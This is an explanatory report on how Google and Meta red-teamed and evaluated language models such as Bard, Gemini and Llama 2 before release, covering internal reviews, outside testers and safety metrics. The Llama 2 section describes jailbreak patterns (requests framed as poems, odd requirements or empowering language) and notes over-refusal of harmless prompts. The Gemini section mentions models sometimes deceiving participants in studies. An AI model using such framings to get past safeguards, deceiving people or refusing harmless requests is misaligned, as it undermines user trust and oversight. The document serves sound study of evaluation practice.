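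Google said that LaMDA had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by the end of 2022. The reviewers were concerned about fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to see human traits in software. Outsiders can't tell from the number of reviews what the reviewers objected to or whether Google followed their advice.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had tested LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient and took this conclusion outside the company. Google dismissed him, as MacLeod (2022) noted in *Google opens up LaMDA for testing* when the AI Test Kitchen app opened. Google's researchers had anticipated his reaction in general terms. Thoppilan and colleagues had warned that people may attribute a personality to such a system even when they know that it is not human. Outsiders had difficulty assessing Lemoine's claim because they had no access to LaMDA when he made it. The AI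 Test Kitchen later gave some of them access, but only to a restricted version that was poorly suited to examining what he had seen.

### PaLM and PaLM 2

Google presented PaLM, a general-purpose language model rather than a chatbot, in a research paper in April 2022. For the paper's safety tests, Google's own researchers mainly measured social bias and toxic language. Such tests apply the same prompts to every model, which makes versions easier to compare, but they cover only the harms their designers chose. Nobody outside Google could rerun them on PaLM in 2022 without the company's permission.

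Google's public summary of PaLM 2, released in May 2023, describes similar work on a larger scale. Google evaluated potential harms and bias across a range of likely uses, including dialogue and classification. It also removed duplicate documents from the training data to reduce memorisation, and analysed how the data represented people. Google did all of this work itself, and there is no good evidence that outside specialists red-teamed PaLM or PaLM 2 before release.

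According to Google Research (2023), some of Google's early safety evaluations relied entirely on human ratings, which were slow, and inconsistent because the company lacked standard definitions of safety. Google later gave the raters guidelines based on its policies and used language models to do some of the rating, with people handling complex or ambiguous cases. Internal reviews may therefore have covered many model outputs and still produced results that were hard to compare.

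Outsiders could examine PaLM 2 more easily once Google made it available through an API. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (September 2023) audited the model by repeatedly prompting it for toxic text. PaLM 2 rated prompts and answers for safety along six dimensions, including toxicity, and returned no answer to prompts it rated highly unsafe. The audit still found horrific content that the model had not rated highly unsafe.

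The researchers then compared PaLM 2's ratings of 12,700 pieces of generated text with scores from Perspective API, a tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and found that the two were correlated. Google had used Perspective's scores in training PaLM 2, so the researchers suspected that the model's ratings had inherited a fault in the tool, though the correlation could have other causes. Internal testing carries a similar risk whenever a developer uses the same tool to train and test a model, because the test may miss the same problems as the training.

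The audit also shows that outsiders could find failures in the safety ratings with black-box access, without the model's weights. They would have needed much more access to find out why the failures occurred. The audit came about four months after the release, so its results could help Google improve later versions but could not affect the launch.

### How Google decided to launch Bard

Google had been cautious about putting language models into its main consumer products. In December 2022, after the success of ChatGPT, its leaders declared a "code red" to speed up its work on generative AI. Employees told Bloomberg that the company then became more willing to take risks, and that its leaders expected the public to forgive a new product's faults as long as Google called it an experiment.

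Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation team, met her reviewers that month, before they had finished assessing the product. Google scores its products in several categories to decide whether they are ready for release. Some categories, such as child safety, still required 100 per cent. Gennai suggested that "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, might not have to reach 99 per cent and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. Bloomberg's article does not explain how Google calculated the scores, so it is hard to tell how much more bias this would have allowed.

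In January 2023 Google laid off at least three members of its responsible AI team, including the head of governance and programmes, as part of about 12,000 job cuts. That month, Croak and Gennai (2023), in *Responsible AI*, introduced what they called the company's most comprehensive report so far on how it applied its principles. A company can have a well-documented process and fewer people to carry it out, but the report would have given outsiders little idea of the pressure that employees were describing.

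Google also asked around 80,000 employees to try Bard, according to Futurism, which cites Bloomberg. The figure is not in the Insurance Journal reprint, and many of those asked may not have taken part. Employees' comments were often harsh. One called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

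Employees gave a lot of feedback, but it was not a systematic test. The comments that reached Bloomberg are probably among the most striking, and they don't show how often Bard gave dangerous advice or how it compared with ChatGPT. Still, a few trials are enough to show that a chatbot can give dangerous advice about scuba diving. Some employees thought that Google had done enough safety testing and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

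In March, reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation saying that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She replied that the decision had not been hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They then approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

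Bloomberg's account relies on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Most of the workers are anonymous, and some may have had reasons to portray the company badly, but screenshots support part of what they said about the employee testing. Gennai did not deny that her team had called Bard unready. Her version of the launch decision differs from Bloomberg's on whether she set that conclusion aside or passed it on to others who did. Her reply roughly matches the procedure for an important product, which left the final decision to senior leaders. If she is right, Google followed its process, which allowed people responsible for products to accept a risk that its reviewers had advised against.

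The review may have had some effect. According to Gennai, the launch came with additional safeguards. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) also describes tests for situations in which people might mistake Bard for a human. In response, Google limited Bard's use of personal pronouns about itself and its claims to be human, which addressed a problem the LaMDA researchers had identified a year earlier. But the available evidence does not show which changes Google made because of the reviewers, or whether those changes dealt with the harms that worried them.

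### Trusted testers and internal reviewers

The trusted testers who received Bard in February 2023 count as external, and they may have asked it about things employees would not have thought of. But their feedback provides much less assurance than the work of the GPT-4 experts or ARC Evals, because Google did not announce that it had given them specific risks to investigate. They don't appear in Bloomberg's account of the launch decision or in Gennai's reply.

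People who used the AI Test Kitchen could report a bad answer, but Google had chosen the tasks and limited what LaMDA would talk about. Their feedback was more useful for improving those demonstrations than for judging how risky the underlying model was.

Internal reviewers had advantages over outside testers. They could get involved before anyone had built a model, when they could still question a project's purpose or choice of training data. They could follow the same model through many versions, as they did with LaMDA, and see confidential product plans that a company would hesitate to show an outside group. Google's own teams could change a model and test it again, which ARC Evals could not do with GPT-4. When Google's reviewers objected to pictures of people, the company could immediately restrict such pictures, even for its own staff.

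These advantages, mostly of access and timing, help reviewers find problems and suggest changes, but Bard's launch shows that finding a problem is not enough. The reviewers worked for the company whose product they were judging. The public learned of their objection only because people spoke to journalists, and Bloomberg's article appeared about a month after the launch. An independent evaluator might not have been able to stop Bard either, but one with the right to publish could have told the public directly that it considered the product unready, and Google would have had to respond before or soon after the launch.

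### Google's reviews after Bard

In April 2023, Bloomberg's sources described Google's internal review process as mostly voluntary. By the end of the year, Google was conducting AI Principles reviews for all its generative AI projects. It completed more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as before. More than 1,000 employees from 39 countries and regions contributed feedback, and hundreds of security and safety specialists took part in an internal red-teaming event. Google's Tulsee Doshi said in a statement to the US Senate that the company had significantly expanded its reviews of early-stage AI work.

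Making the reviews general meant that a team could no longer avoid one by not asking for it, but this change alone did not give reviewers more power to stop a launch. The number of reviews more than doubled, so each may have received less attention unless the number of reviewers also grew.

Outsiders became more involved in the same year. Google took part in a red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where more than 2,000 people tested language models from several companies. It also worked with community groups such as the Equitable AI Research Round Table to learn about harms that its own tests might have missed. It began to work with independent outside groups on Gemini. Google still describes its main process as internal, with four phases from early research to monitoring after launch, and it published its latest progress report on the subject in 2026 (Google).

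## How outside groups tested Gemini

Google had independent groups test Gemini, the family of models that replaced PaLM 2 in Bard. These groups designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, so they were more like ARC Evals than like the volunteers and crowdworkers who had tested LaMDA. But Google's detailed account of their work is about Gemini Ultra, the largest model in the family, which Google released in February 2024. By then Bard had been running on the smaller Gemini Pro for about two months, and there is much less evidence that outsiders tested Pro before its launch.

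### What Google's own researchers had recommended

Seven months before Gemini appeared, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out how developers should test models for dangerous capabilities. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and others came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. The paper did not bind any of these organisations, but it indicates what some of Google's researchers considered adequate testing.

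Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations from three kinds of people. The developer's own staff were indispensable because they knew how the model worked and had deeper access than an API can provide. Outside researchers, probably working through an API, could explore the model freely or test it for particular properties. External auditors would have the more formal job of judging whether the model was safe to release, or of supplying evidence for that judgement. Shevlane and colleagues thought there were too few such auditors and recommended that governments require external audits of highly capable models.

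They also recommended that outsiders be able to test a model at several stages of development, because testing it only after a long development process, especially fine-tuning for safety, may reveal little about the abilities of the underlying pre-trained model. They wanted tests both with and without additions such as safety filters. They also expected evaluators to try to draw out hidden abilities, for instance by fine-tuning the model or trying different kinds of prompts.

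Finding out what a model can do takes time. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better on some tasks when prompted to reason step by step. An evaluator with only a few days might easily have missed this. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for testing before release, including a minimum for outside evaluators.

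They were more cautious about publication. They recommended that developers consider reporting their results and sharing their risk assessments before release, but warned that some results could show an attacker what is possible, and that competitors might rush out their own models after seeing them. These are good reasons to withhold a dangerous prompt or a technique for getting round safeguards, but much weaker reasons to withhold the testers' names or how many weeks they had.

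The paper's examples of early work also give an idea of how far each company had got by May 2023. They include ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. The example from Google DeepMind is a game called "Make-me-say", which its own researchers ran to measure a simple form of manipulation. In the game, a model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word.

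### The two editions of the Gemini report

Most of the public information about Gemini's outside testers comes from Google's *Gemini* (2023), a technical report that Google later expanded. The first edition, published on 6 December 2023, the day Gemini launched, has one paragraph on external evaluations. According to this paragraph, partners outside Google stress-tested the models on a range of issues, including those in the commitments that AI companies had made at the White House that July. The partners designed their tests independently, used both structured tests and open-ended red teaming, and reported periodically to Google DeepMind.

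The paragraph does not name any of the partners, give their results or specify which of Gemini's three sizes they tested. Google did publish results from some of its own safety work in the same edition. For example, after it trained Gemini Pro to be more accurate, the share of inaccurate answers on one set of factual questions fell from 7.9 to 3.4 per cent.

In a footnote, Google promised to add more detail before Gemini Ultra became generally available. The later edition does describe the procedure at some length. It refers to "a small set of independent external groups", which Google had chosen for their expertise in four areas:

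- autonomous replication, the subject of ARC's work on GPT-4
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyberattacks and cybersecurity
- risks to society, including unfair treatment of different groups, political neutrality, factual accuracy and the release of hazardous information

The first three items on the list concern dangerous capabilities, which Google's tests of LaMDA had largely left out. The fourth is closer to Google's earlier work. Google had therefore changed what it tested its models for, as well as who tested them.

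Even the later edition's section on these groups leaves out their names, how many there were, whether Google paid them and what they found. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard that outside researchers published two months before Gemini, gives a developer credit for third-party risk evaluation only if the results are public and the developer refers to them in its own materials. Neither edition's account of the external groups would meet that standard.

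The rule is demanding but reasonable, because without the results outsiders cannot distinguish a thorough test from a superficial one.

### How the groups worked

Google told each group which subjects to cover. The groups then chose their own methods, wrote their own prompts and prepared their reports without Google, although Google's experts could advise them based on the results of internal tests. The groups had much more freedom than OpenAI's GPT-4 experts, who followed OpenAI's instructions. Most of the groups would count as independent evaluators.

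The groups were less independent in other ways. Google chose the groups, the version of the model and the length of the test, and it received the reports. In its account, Google does not mention whether the groups could publish their findings, as ARC Evals did in 2023. As with GPT-2's research partners, the groups may have been less willing to criticize because they wanted to keep their access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe a model also risk legal threats.

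The groups had black-box access to a December 2023 checkpoint of Gemini Ultra. Some used a chat window. Others used Google's cloud service to send prompts in large batches, which suited groups that wanted to measure how often a behavior occurred instead of looking for individual failures. They could adjust a few settings, including the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. They did not get the weights or the pre-trained model, and they could not search the pre-training data.

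Google said the testing lasted "a number of weeks". If the groups finished before Ultra's release on 8 February 2024, they had ten weeks at most, and probably fewer. The checkpoint they tested may also have differed from the model Google released. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Introducing Gemini* on 6 December that outside parties were still red-teaming Ultra and that the company would fine-tune it further before making it broadly available. Someone would then have had to test the model again to find out whether the fine-tuning had fixed the problems.

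### Why the filters mattered

The groups received Ultra after safety fine-tuning, with safety filters on by default. Groups that used the cloud service could weaken or turn off some of the filters, but Google wanted most of the outside testing done with them on, to see how the complete system would behave for an ordinary user.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) likewise recommends that outside testers work with the features users will get. If a filter reliably blocks instructions for making a nerve agent, testing without it exaggerates the immediate danger to the public. Such a test also can't show whether the filter fails on requests in another language or blocks a student's harmless chemistry question.

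But a test with filters cannot show what the model itself can do. If a chemist asks for those instructions fifty times and is refused every time, the model may be unable to produce them, it may be able to but have been trained to refuse, or the filter may have removed a correct answer before the chemist saw it. Although the result is the same for someone using the product that day, the reason matters to anyone who wants to know what would happen if a user found a jailbreak, or if somebody stole the weights and removed the safeguards.

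Turning off the filters solves only part of this problem, because the model itself can still refuse. Shevlane and colleagues therefore also wanted tests of the pre-trained model and tests that involve fine-tuning. The outside groups could attempt jailbreaks, and a successful one would have been strong evidence that the model had a dangerous ability, but a failed one would have been much weaker evidence that it didn't.

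Google's employees worked under fewer restrictions. They ran the company's main content-safety tests on the model without filters, to learn about the model itself. For its adversary simulations, in which a red team plays a particular attacker with particular aims, Google considered attackers ranging from a determined amateur with a few hours to someone who could fine-tune the model. Google therefore did much of what its researchers had recommended, but it gave deeper access mainly to its own staff.

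Later research supports the worry about access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that black-box audits are not enough for a rigorous safety assessment, and cites studies suggesting that they detect too few risks. Developers have legitimate concerns about giving outsiders more access, since they might leak trade secrets and supporting them takes staff time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers such leaks unlikely, and argues that technical safeguards and practices from other industries could probably deal with both problems.

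### What Google published about dangerous capabilities

The later edition omits the outside groups' findings but describes Google's own tests in the same areas in some detail. To test cybersecurity skills, Google gave the models a command line and set them "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Ultra solved various entry-level challenges, but both Ultra and Pro struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. Both were also poor at spotting vulnerabilities in source code.

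Google also built agents on Pro and Ultra and gave them tasks related to acquiring resources and improving themselves, citing work by Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals. The agents did not come close to completing most of the tasks. In studies with human participants, the models sometimes deceived or influenced people, but the results were mixed.

For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google asked the models 50 adversarial questions in each area, and specialists judged how accurate the answers were and how useful they would be to a non-expert. For chemical risks, Google used more than 360 questions with fixed answers and graded them without human raters. This kind of test is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it measures knowledge of chemical hazards more than the ability to guide somebody through making a weapon. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information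 that would lead to catastrophic harm.

The outside groups also examined autonomous replication, cyberattacks and weapons, so their reports would have been a useful check on Google's conclusions about the most serious risks, which rest on Google's own tests. If a separate team using different methods had also found that Ultra could not plan a long cyberattack, the result would be considerably more convincing. Readers would also have wanted to know the reasons for any disagreement.

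Outsiders may have contributed to one published finding. In the adversary simulations, which combined Google staff with external experts, simple jailbreaks got early versions of the model to produce material promoting violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google used the finding to improve later versions. It did not specify which weaknesses the external experts had found, and they worked within Google's exercise, so this is better evidence that red teaming helped than that independent testing did.

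### Gemini Pro's launch in Bard

Google moved Bard to a version of Gemini Pro on 6 December 2023, in English and in more than 170 countries and territories. Developers got access to Pro through an API a week later. The detailed account of testing by outside groups covers a December 2023 checkpoint of a different model, so it is not evidence that outside groups tested Pro before the public began to use it.

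The launch material also leaves it unclear whether outside groups tested Pro. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that external experts were stress-testing "our models" to find blind spots in Google's internal evaluations, and the first edition of the technical report used similar language. Both statements could include Pro. But Pichai and Hassabis mentioned red teaming by trusted external parties when explaining why Ultra was not yet ready, and said nothing comparable about Pro.

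The announcement for Bard users, *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* (Hsiao, 2023), focused on quality. It reported that Gemini Pro had beaten GPT-3.5 on six of eight standard benchmarks, and that third-party raters who did not know which chatbot they were judging preferred Bard to the leading free alternatives. These raters may well have been outsiders, but they were comparing answers, and people can prefer a chatbot that also gives dangerous advice when asked.

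Google's system card for Bard with Gemini Pro has more on safety. Three internal teams wrote large sets of hostile prompts and prompts on sensitive subjects, and measured how often Bard gave an unsafe answer with its safeguards in place. One of the teams checked that the rates met Google's goals for the launch, but the card includes neither the rates nor the goals. The only outsiders it mentions in connection with testing are users who tried experimental releases. Google described its overall safety strategy as highly confidential and commercially sensitive, and argued that publishing it could put users at risk.

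An outside group may therefore have red-teamed Pro before launch, but Google did not clearly document such a test. Outside testing most likely focused on Ultra. That would have been defensible if the main concern was dangerous capabilities, since there were few qualified evaluators and Pro, the weaker model, probably could not carry out an attack that Ultra could not.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to everyday harms, because a smaller model can be just as likely to insult someone or give bad medical advice. Google's tests found similar safety problems in Pro and Ultra, with medical advice and harassment among the weakest areas for both. For those risks, it would have made more sense to start with Pro, which was about to reach the public. Google could still have used the findings on Ultra to improve Pro later, but people who used Bard in December would not have benefited.

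### The testers of Gemini Advanced

Even for Ultra, the outside groups tested a different variant from the one chatbot users received. Google fine-tuned two variants of each model, one for developers and one for its own chatbot, and the groups tested the developers' variant. The chatbot with Ultra, which Google had announced as Bard Advanced and released as Gemini Advanced, also had additional safety measures.

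Google arranged separate tests of Gemini Advanced. These involved several thousand times as many people as a small set of specialist groups would likely have, but most were employees and many were just trying out the product.

| Testers | Relation to Google | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of dogfooders | Employees | About 100,000 queries or conversations in the first 14 hours |
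| 164 trained testers in 24 countries | Employees | More than 1,400 queries or conversations, as part of red teaming |
| 120 "priority" users | Outsiders, including influencers and "thought-leaders" | Feedback through the product and some interviews |
| 50 power users | Outsiders recruited through a vendor | Tests in a range of areas |
| Security testers, number unpublished | Outsiders recruited through an agency | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and attacks on the user interface |

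The figures are a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. The dogfooders produced far more conversations than the trained testers, but a conversation counted the same whether an employee asked for a recipe or spent an hour trying to get instructions for a poison. Google received only about 190 survey responses from the dogfooders and held 11 interview sessions with them. The 164 testers averaged fewer than nine queries or conversations each, though many were subject specialists and Google had trained them.

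Of the outside groups, the security testers most clearly did red teaming. They looked for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes an input that gets the system to do something it should not. They count as contracted testers because the agency was involved, although Google did not explain how much freedom they had to choose their methods.

The 120 priority users were more like the trusted testers who had tried Bard a year before. Google asked them about safety and about the chatbot's personality, coding skills and accuracy. Like other early users, most were probably not looking for ways the chatbot could cause harm. Influencers may also have had their own reasons for wanting early access to a new Google product.

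The 50 power users are harder to classify. A vendor recruited them, which suggests a more organised exercise, but Google said only that they tested across a range of areas. It published no separate results for the three programmes and did not date them, so some of this work may have continued after the launch. Counting the 170 users with the independent groups would wrongly suggest that hundreds of outsiders had red-teamed Gemini.

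Google also had some protection against a common weakness of internal testing, that a team may learn to pass its own tests. A group outside the model's development team ran what the company called assurance evaluations, kept the test questions secret from the developers, and gave them only general conclusions. This is close to the separate internal safety function that Shevlane and colleagues had suggested. This separation makes the results more trustworthy, but the testers still worked for Google, as did the reviewers who objected to Bard.

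### Outside testing of later Gemini models

Google disclosed more about the outside testers of its next model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Several groups tested a February 2024 checkpoint, again with black-box access for a number of weeks. Google said that it had paid them and that they came from universities, civil society and business. Some worked on the tests full-time, and others one to three days a week. They could use a chat interface and an API, and could weaken or turn off the safety filters.

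The groups again designed their own tests. Some attacked the model by hand and described what they found, while others built automated tests and reported figures. The groups met regularly with Google's teams to present their work and get advice on what to do next. These meetings may have saved them from repeating tests Google had already run, but they also gave the company more influence over the direction of the work. Google published some of the results in its technical report, a clear improvement on what it did for Gemini 1.0.

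Disclosure became controversial again in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March but did not publish its model card, a short document about the model and its tests, until about three weeks later. Google considered the March version experimental, but critics, who eventually included 60 British parliamentarians, replied that the public was already using it and accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. Similarly, in December 2023, Gemini Pro was in public use before Google had published its fuller account of outside testing. In both cases Google may have done the tests in time, but outsiders could not examine the evidence when the model came out.

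In November 2025, Google named some of the outside evaluators of Gemini 3, including Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access. Even without results, readers can use the names to check whether an evaluator has the right expertise or a financial interest in the company, and journalists know whom to ask. In September 2026 Google confirmed a test by another outside firm, Irregular.

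Outside testing is still not a fixed requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework that uses "CCLs", or critical capability levels, Google DeepMind's term for the thresholds at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. Under this framework, the developer "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a threshold. The framework does not mention having outsiders replicate the developer's evaluations, and it scores 10 per cent on that criterion.

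The wording leaves the developer to decide when it needs outside help. A company is likely to ask for help when it knows it lacks expertise, such as in nuclear weapons. It is less likely to ask when it is confident in a wrong result, which is when an independent evaluator would be most valuable. European rules may eventually reduce this discretion. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that the code does not explain what that means in practice.

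## How Meta red-teamed Llama 2 before releasing its weights

Before Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, more than 350 people tried to make the model misbehave. Some were contract workers or came from outside vendors, so the testing was partly external. But Meta ran the exercises and reported the results itself, and it didn't say how many testers were outsiders. This was still a large change for Meta, which had relied mainly on automated tests for its earlier language models.

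### Meta's earlier releases

In May 2022 Meta released OPT, a family of models meant to replicate GPT-3. *OPT* (2022) reports tests of the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a standard way of scoring the answers. In one benchmark, the model continues a piece of text and a tool rates how toxic the continuation is. Meta's researchers sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and found OPT more likely to produce toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. OPT was also better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements. The researchers suspected both results came partly from the unmoderated social media discussions in OPT's training data.

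The researchers considered adversarial prompts "trivial to find". They knew of ways to reduce toxicity and bias but did not apply them, because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3. They thought the technology was not ready for commercial use, so they gave the largest version only to researchers, under a non-commercial licence, and hoped this would focus work on its limitations first. In effect, Meta left much of the outside testing until after the release. The plan was reasonable for a research model, but it depended on the weights staying with researchers.

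BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, had more contact with outsiders. Its largest version was built on OPT. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk talked to the chatbot and marked whether each reply was consistent, knowledgeable, factually correct and engaging. These contracted testers were judging its conversation, not trying to get harmful answers.

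Meta tested safety mostly with automated tools. Before Meta added safeguards, the largest version gave fewer unsafe replies than a much smaller version in three of four settings. In the fourth, which used adversarial prompts, the tools flagged 27.8 per cent of the largest version's replies and 21.7 per cent of the smaller version's. Meta then added a safety classifier and a list of suspect keywords, and the chatbot changed the subject if either flagged its reply or the user's message.

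The researchers argued that perhaps the best test of safety was performance in real conversations with real people. Users flagged about 15 of 9,197 messages from the largest version (0.16 per cent) as rude or inappropriate. This probably understates the problem because users rated only a small share of messages. Some users were also trying to provoke the chatbot and had little reason to complain when they succeeded.

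The public release of Galactica in November 2022 went worse. Meta had trained the model on scientific literature to help organise scientific knowledge, and *Galactica* (2022) emphasises its results on demanding benchmarks. The largest version scored 20.4 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, while the much larger PaLM scored 8.8 per cent. But such scores don't measure how often a model will write a convincing, false article on request. Users of the web demonstration soon published examples of fluent scientific nonsense, and Meta took the demonstration down within days.

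For LLaMA, released in February 2023, Meta returned to benchmarks of toxicity and social bias. *LLaMA* (2023) acknowledges that these tests are "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but somebody leaked them online about a week after the announcement. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of misuse before the release.

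The leak showed that Meta could not rely on an application form to keep a model among researchers. With Llama 2, the company largely stopped trying to restrict access and let anyone who accepted the licence download the model and use it commercially. Testing before the release therefore mattered more than it had for OPT.

### The people who tested Llama 2

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, describe a series of exercises with "various groups of internal employees, contract workers, and external vendors". The 350 testers included specialists in:

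- cybersecurity, software engineering and machine learning
- election fraud and misinformation on social media
- law, policy, civil rights and ethics
- responsible AI
- creative writing

Meta also included people from a variety of social and ethnic backgrounds. The red team was much larger than the group of about 50 experts who tested GPT-4, and some of its members had skills that a panel of scientists would probably lack. The creative writers may have been especially useful, because asking for a song or a story was one of the best ways to get round the model's safeguards.

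Touvron and colleagues do not say how many of the 350 people were employees and how many were outsiders. In their acknowledgements they thank a "large internal red team" and name 18 organisers, which suggests that employees did much of the work. But the phrase may not cover everyone who took part, so the outsiders could have been a handful of consultants or most of the group.

Meta also mentions no outside group that chose its own questions or wrote its own report. From what Meta published, the outsiders were contracted testers, and the public had no obvious way to learn whether any of them thought Llama 2 was unready. OpenAI at least named 41 of its GPT-4 testers, so a journalist could ask them whether they agreed with OpenAI's account.

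As part of the model's safety training, Meta asked a separate group of trained annotators to write prompts that might provoke an unsafe answer, and then to write the answer the model should have given. It is unclear whether the figure of 350 includes them. Annotators had to pass four tests to qualify. One of these partly covered sensitive topics and required them to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 per cent of the answers. This made their work more consistent, but it may have excluded people who would have objected to answers that Meta found acceptable.

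### From a conversation to a change in the model

At the start of an exercise, Meta gave the red teamers definitions of the risks and only a few examples of dangerous conversations. It then assigned each person to a subteam that focused on one category of risk or one kind of attack. The risks included criminal planning, human trafficking, privacy violations, and bad medical or financial advice. The attacks included hypothetical questions, deliberate misspellings and long conversations.

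After each conversation, the red teamer recorded which risks it involved and rated how serious they were on a five-point scale. Meta then analysed all the conversations, including their length and how they were distributed across the risks. Using subteams made it less likely that everyone would try the same obvious insults, as many of LaMDA's testers had. But Meta had chosen the categories, so the subteams were less likely to find risks it had not thought of.

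The red teamers found several patterns in early versions of the model:

- At first, the model gave unsafe answers with no sign that anything was wrong with them. Slightly later versions called the request inappropriate and then answered it anyway.
- A tester could often overcome a refusal by adding an odd requirement or asking for a poem.
- Harmful requests often succeeded when the tester wrapped them in positive, progressive and empowering language.

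Findings like these help developers fix a model more than a single failure rate does. If the model refuses a direct request but fulfills it when asked for a poem, it has probably learned to avoid certain wordings more than the harm itself, and the developer can train it on examples in many styles. According to Touvron and colleagues, the latest versions no longer condemned a request before fulfilling it.

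Meta used conversations from the exercises to fine-tune Llama 2-Chat, the dialogue version of the model. It also used them to train reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. These reward models, including one specifically for safety, scored Llama 2-Chat's answers during further fine-tuning. The paper shows the effect of this further fine-tuning with a request for a scam email. An early version of Llama 2-Chat wrote a plea for $10,000 from a supposed robbery victim, and a later version refused.

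Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Meta trained six variants with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. With more safety data, the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same, but the model wrongly refused more questions. These refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 per cent even with all the safety data. They were much more common on a set of 210 prompts that sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

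### How much safer the model became

To track progress between rounds, Meta calculated what it called the robustness of the model, written γ (gamma). This is the average number of prompts per person per hour that got a violating response:

γ = violating prompts found ÷ (number of testers × hours each person tested)

Despite the name, a lower γ means a more robust model. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining.

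If ten people each tested the model for five hours, they would find about 90 prompts that get a violating response at the rate of 1.8 per person per hour, and about 22 at the rate of 0.45. The average time between successes for each tester would rise from 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours.

The model very likely improved, since Meta was training it on attacks that had worked. But it is hard to tell how much of the fourfold drop in γ came from the model, because γ also depends on how the testers spend their time. For example, if one prompt in ten succeeds in both an early round and a late one, early testers who write 18 short prompts an hour will produce a γ of 1.8. Late testers who hold long conversations and write only four or five prompts an hour will produce a γ of about 0.45, even though the model is just as easy to attack.

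Changes in the group of testers could raise or lower γ. Returning testers have learned which tricks work, so they may find more violations than new ones would, and the fall in γ would then understate the model's improvement. Testers who are tired or out of ideas may find fewer. The subject matters too, because it may be easier to get bad medical advice out of a model than a plan for human trafficking. "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" does not give the number of people or hours in each round, or explain whether the mix of risks and attacks stayed the same, so readers can't adjust for these differences.

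Meta could have separated these effects by giving the same testers the old and new versions in random order, without telling them which was which. This would have cost more, and Meta ran the exercises mainly to find problems to fix. Changing the attacks from round to round makes sense for that purpose, even though it makes γ harder to interpret.

γ also treats all violations as equal. The red teamers had rated the seriousness of each conversation, but an offensive joke and instructions for a bomb count the same in the final figure. And the published example is for the smallest model in the family. The largest had ten times as many parameters, and its γ could have been quite different.

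Meta's other measure was the rejection rate, the share of prompts that had triggered violating responses in the previous exercise but that a new candidate version handled safely. It averaged 90 per cent. In the example above, about 81 of the 90 successful prompts would have stopped working.

This is a good way to check whether Meta had fixed the problems its testers reported. It is much weaker evidence that the model would resist new attacks, because Meta also used data from the exercises for training. The model may have learned to refuse those requests without learning to refuse them when reworded. Both measures would also improve if the model refused more of everything, so they need to be read alongside the false refusal rate.

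### The test with 2,000 adversarial prompts

Meta also ran a more standardised evaluation, comparing Llama 2-Chat with other chatbots on roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, of which 1,351 were single messages and 623 involved several turns of conversation. Three people scored each response from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 meant the response was unsafe, 3 meant it was safe but unhelpful or otherwise badly flawed, and 5 meant it was safe and very helpful. The majority decided whether a response was a violation.

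Every model answered the same prompts, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of γ. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of the other models, which included ChatGPT and the open model Falcon. All the models tended to do worse in longer conversations. Llama 2-Chat had relatively more violations when it gave medical, legal or financial advice, sometimes because it left out a warning that it was not a professional.

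Falcon's results show why Meta asked about helpfulness as well as safety. Falcon had a low violation rate, and its answers were usually only one or two sentences long, which left less room for anything unsafe. But many of them got a 3, the rating for answers that were safe but unhelpful.

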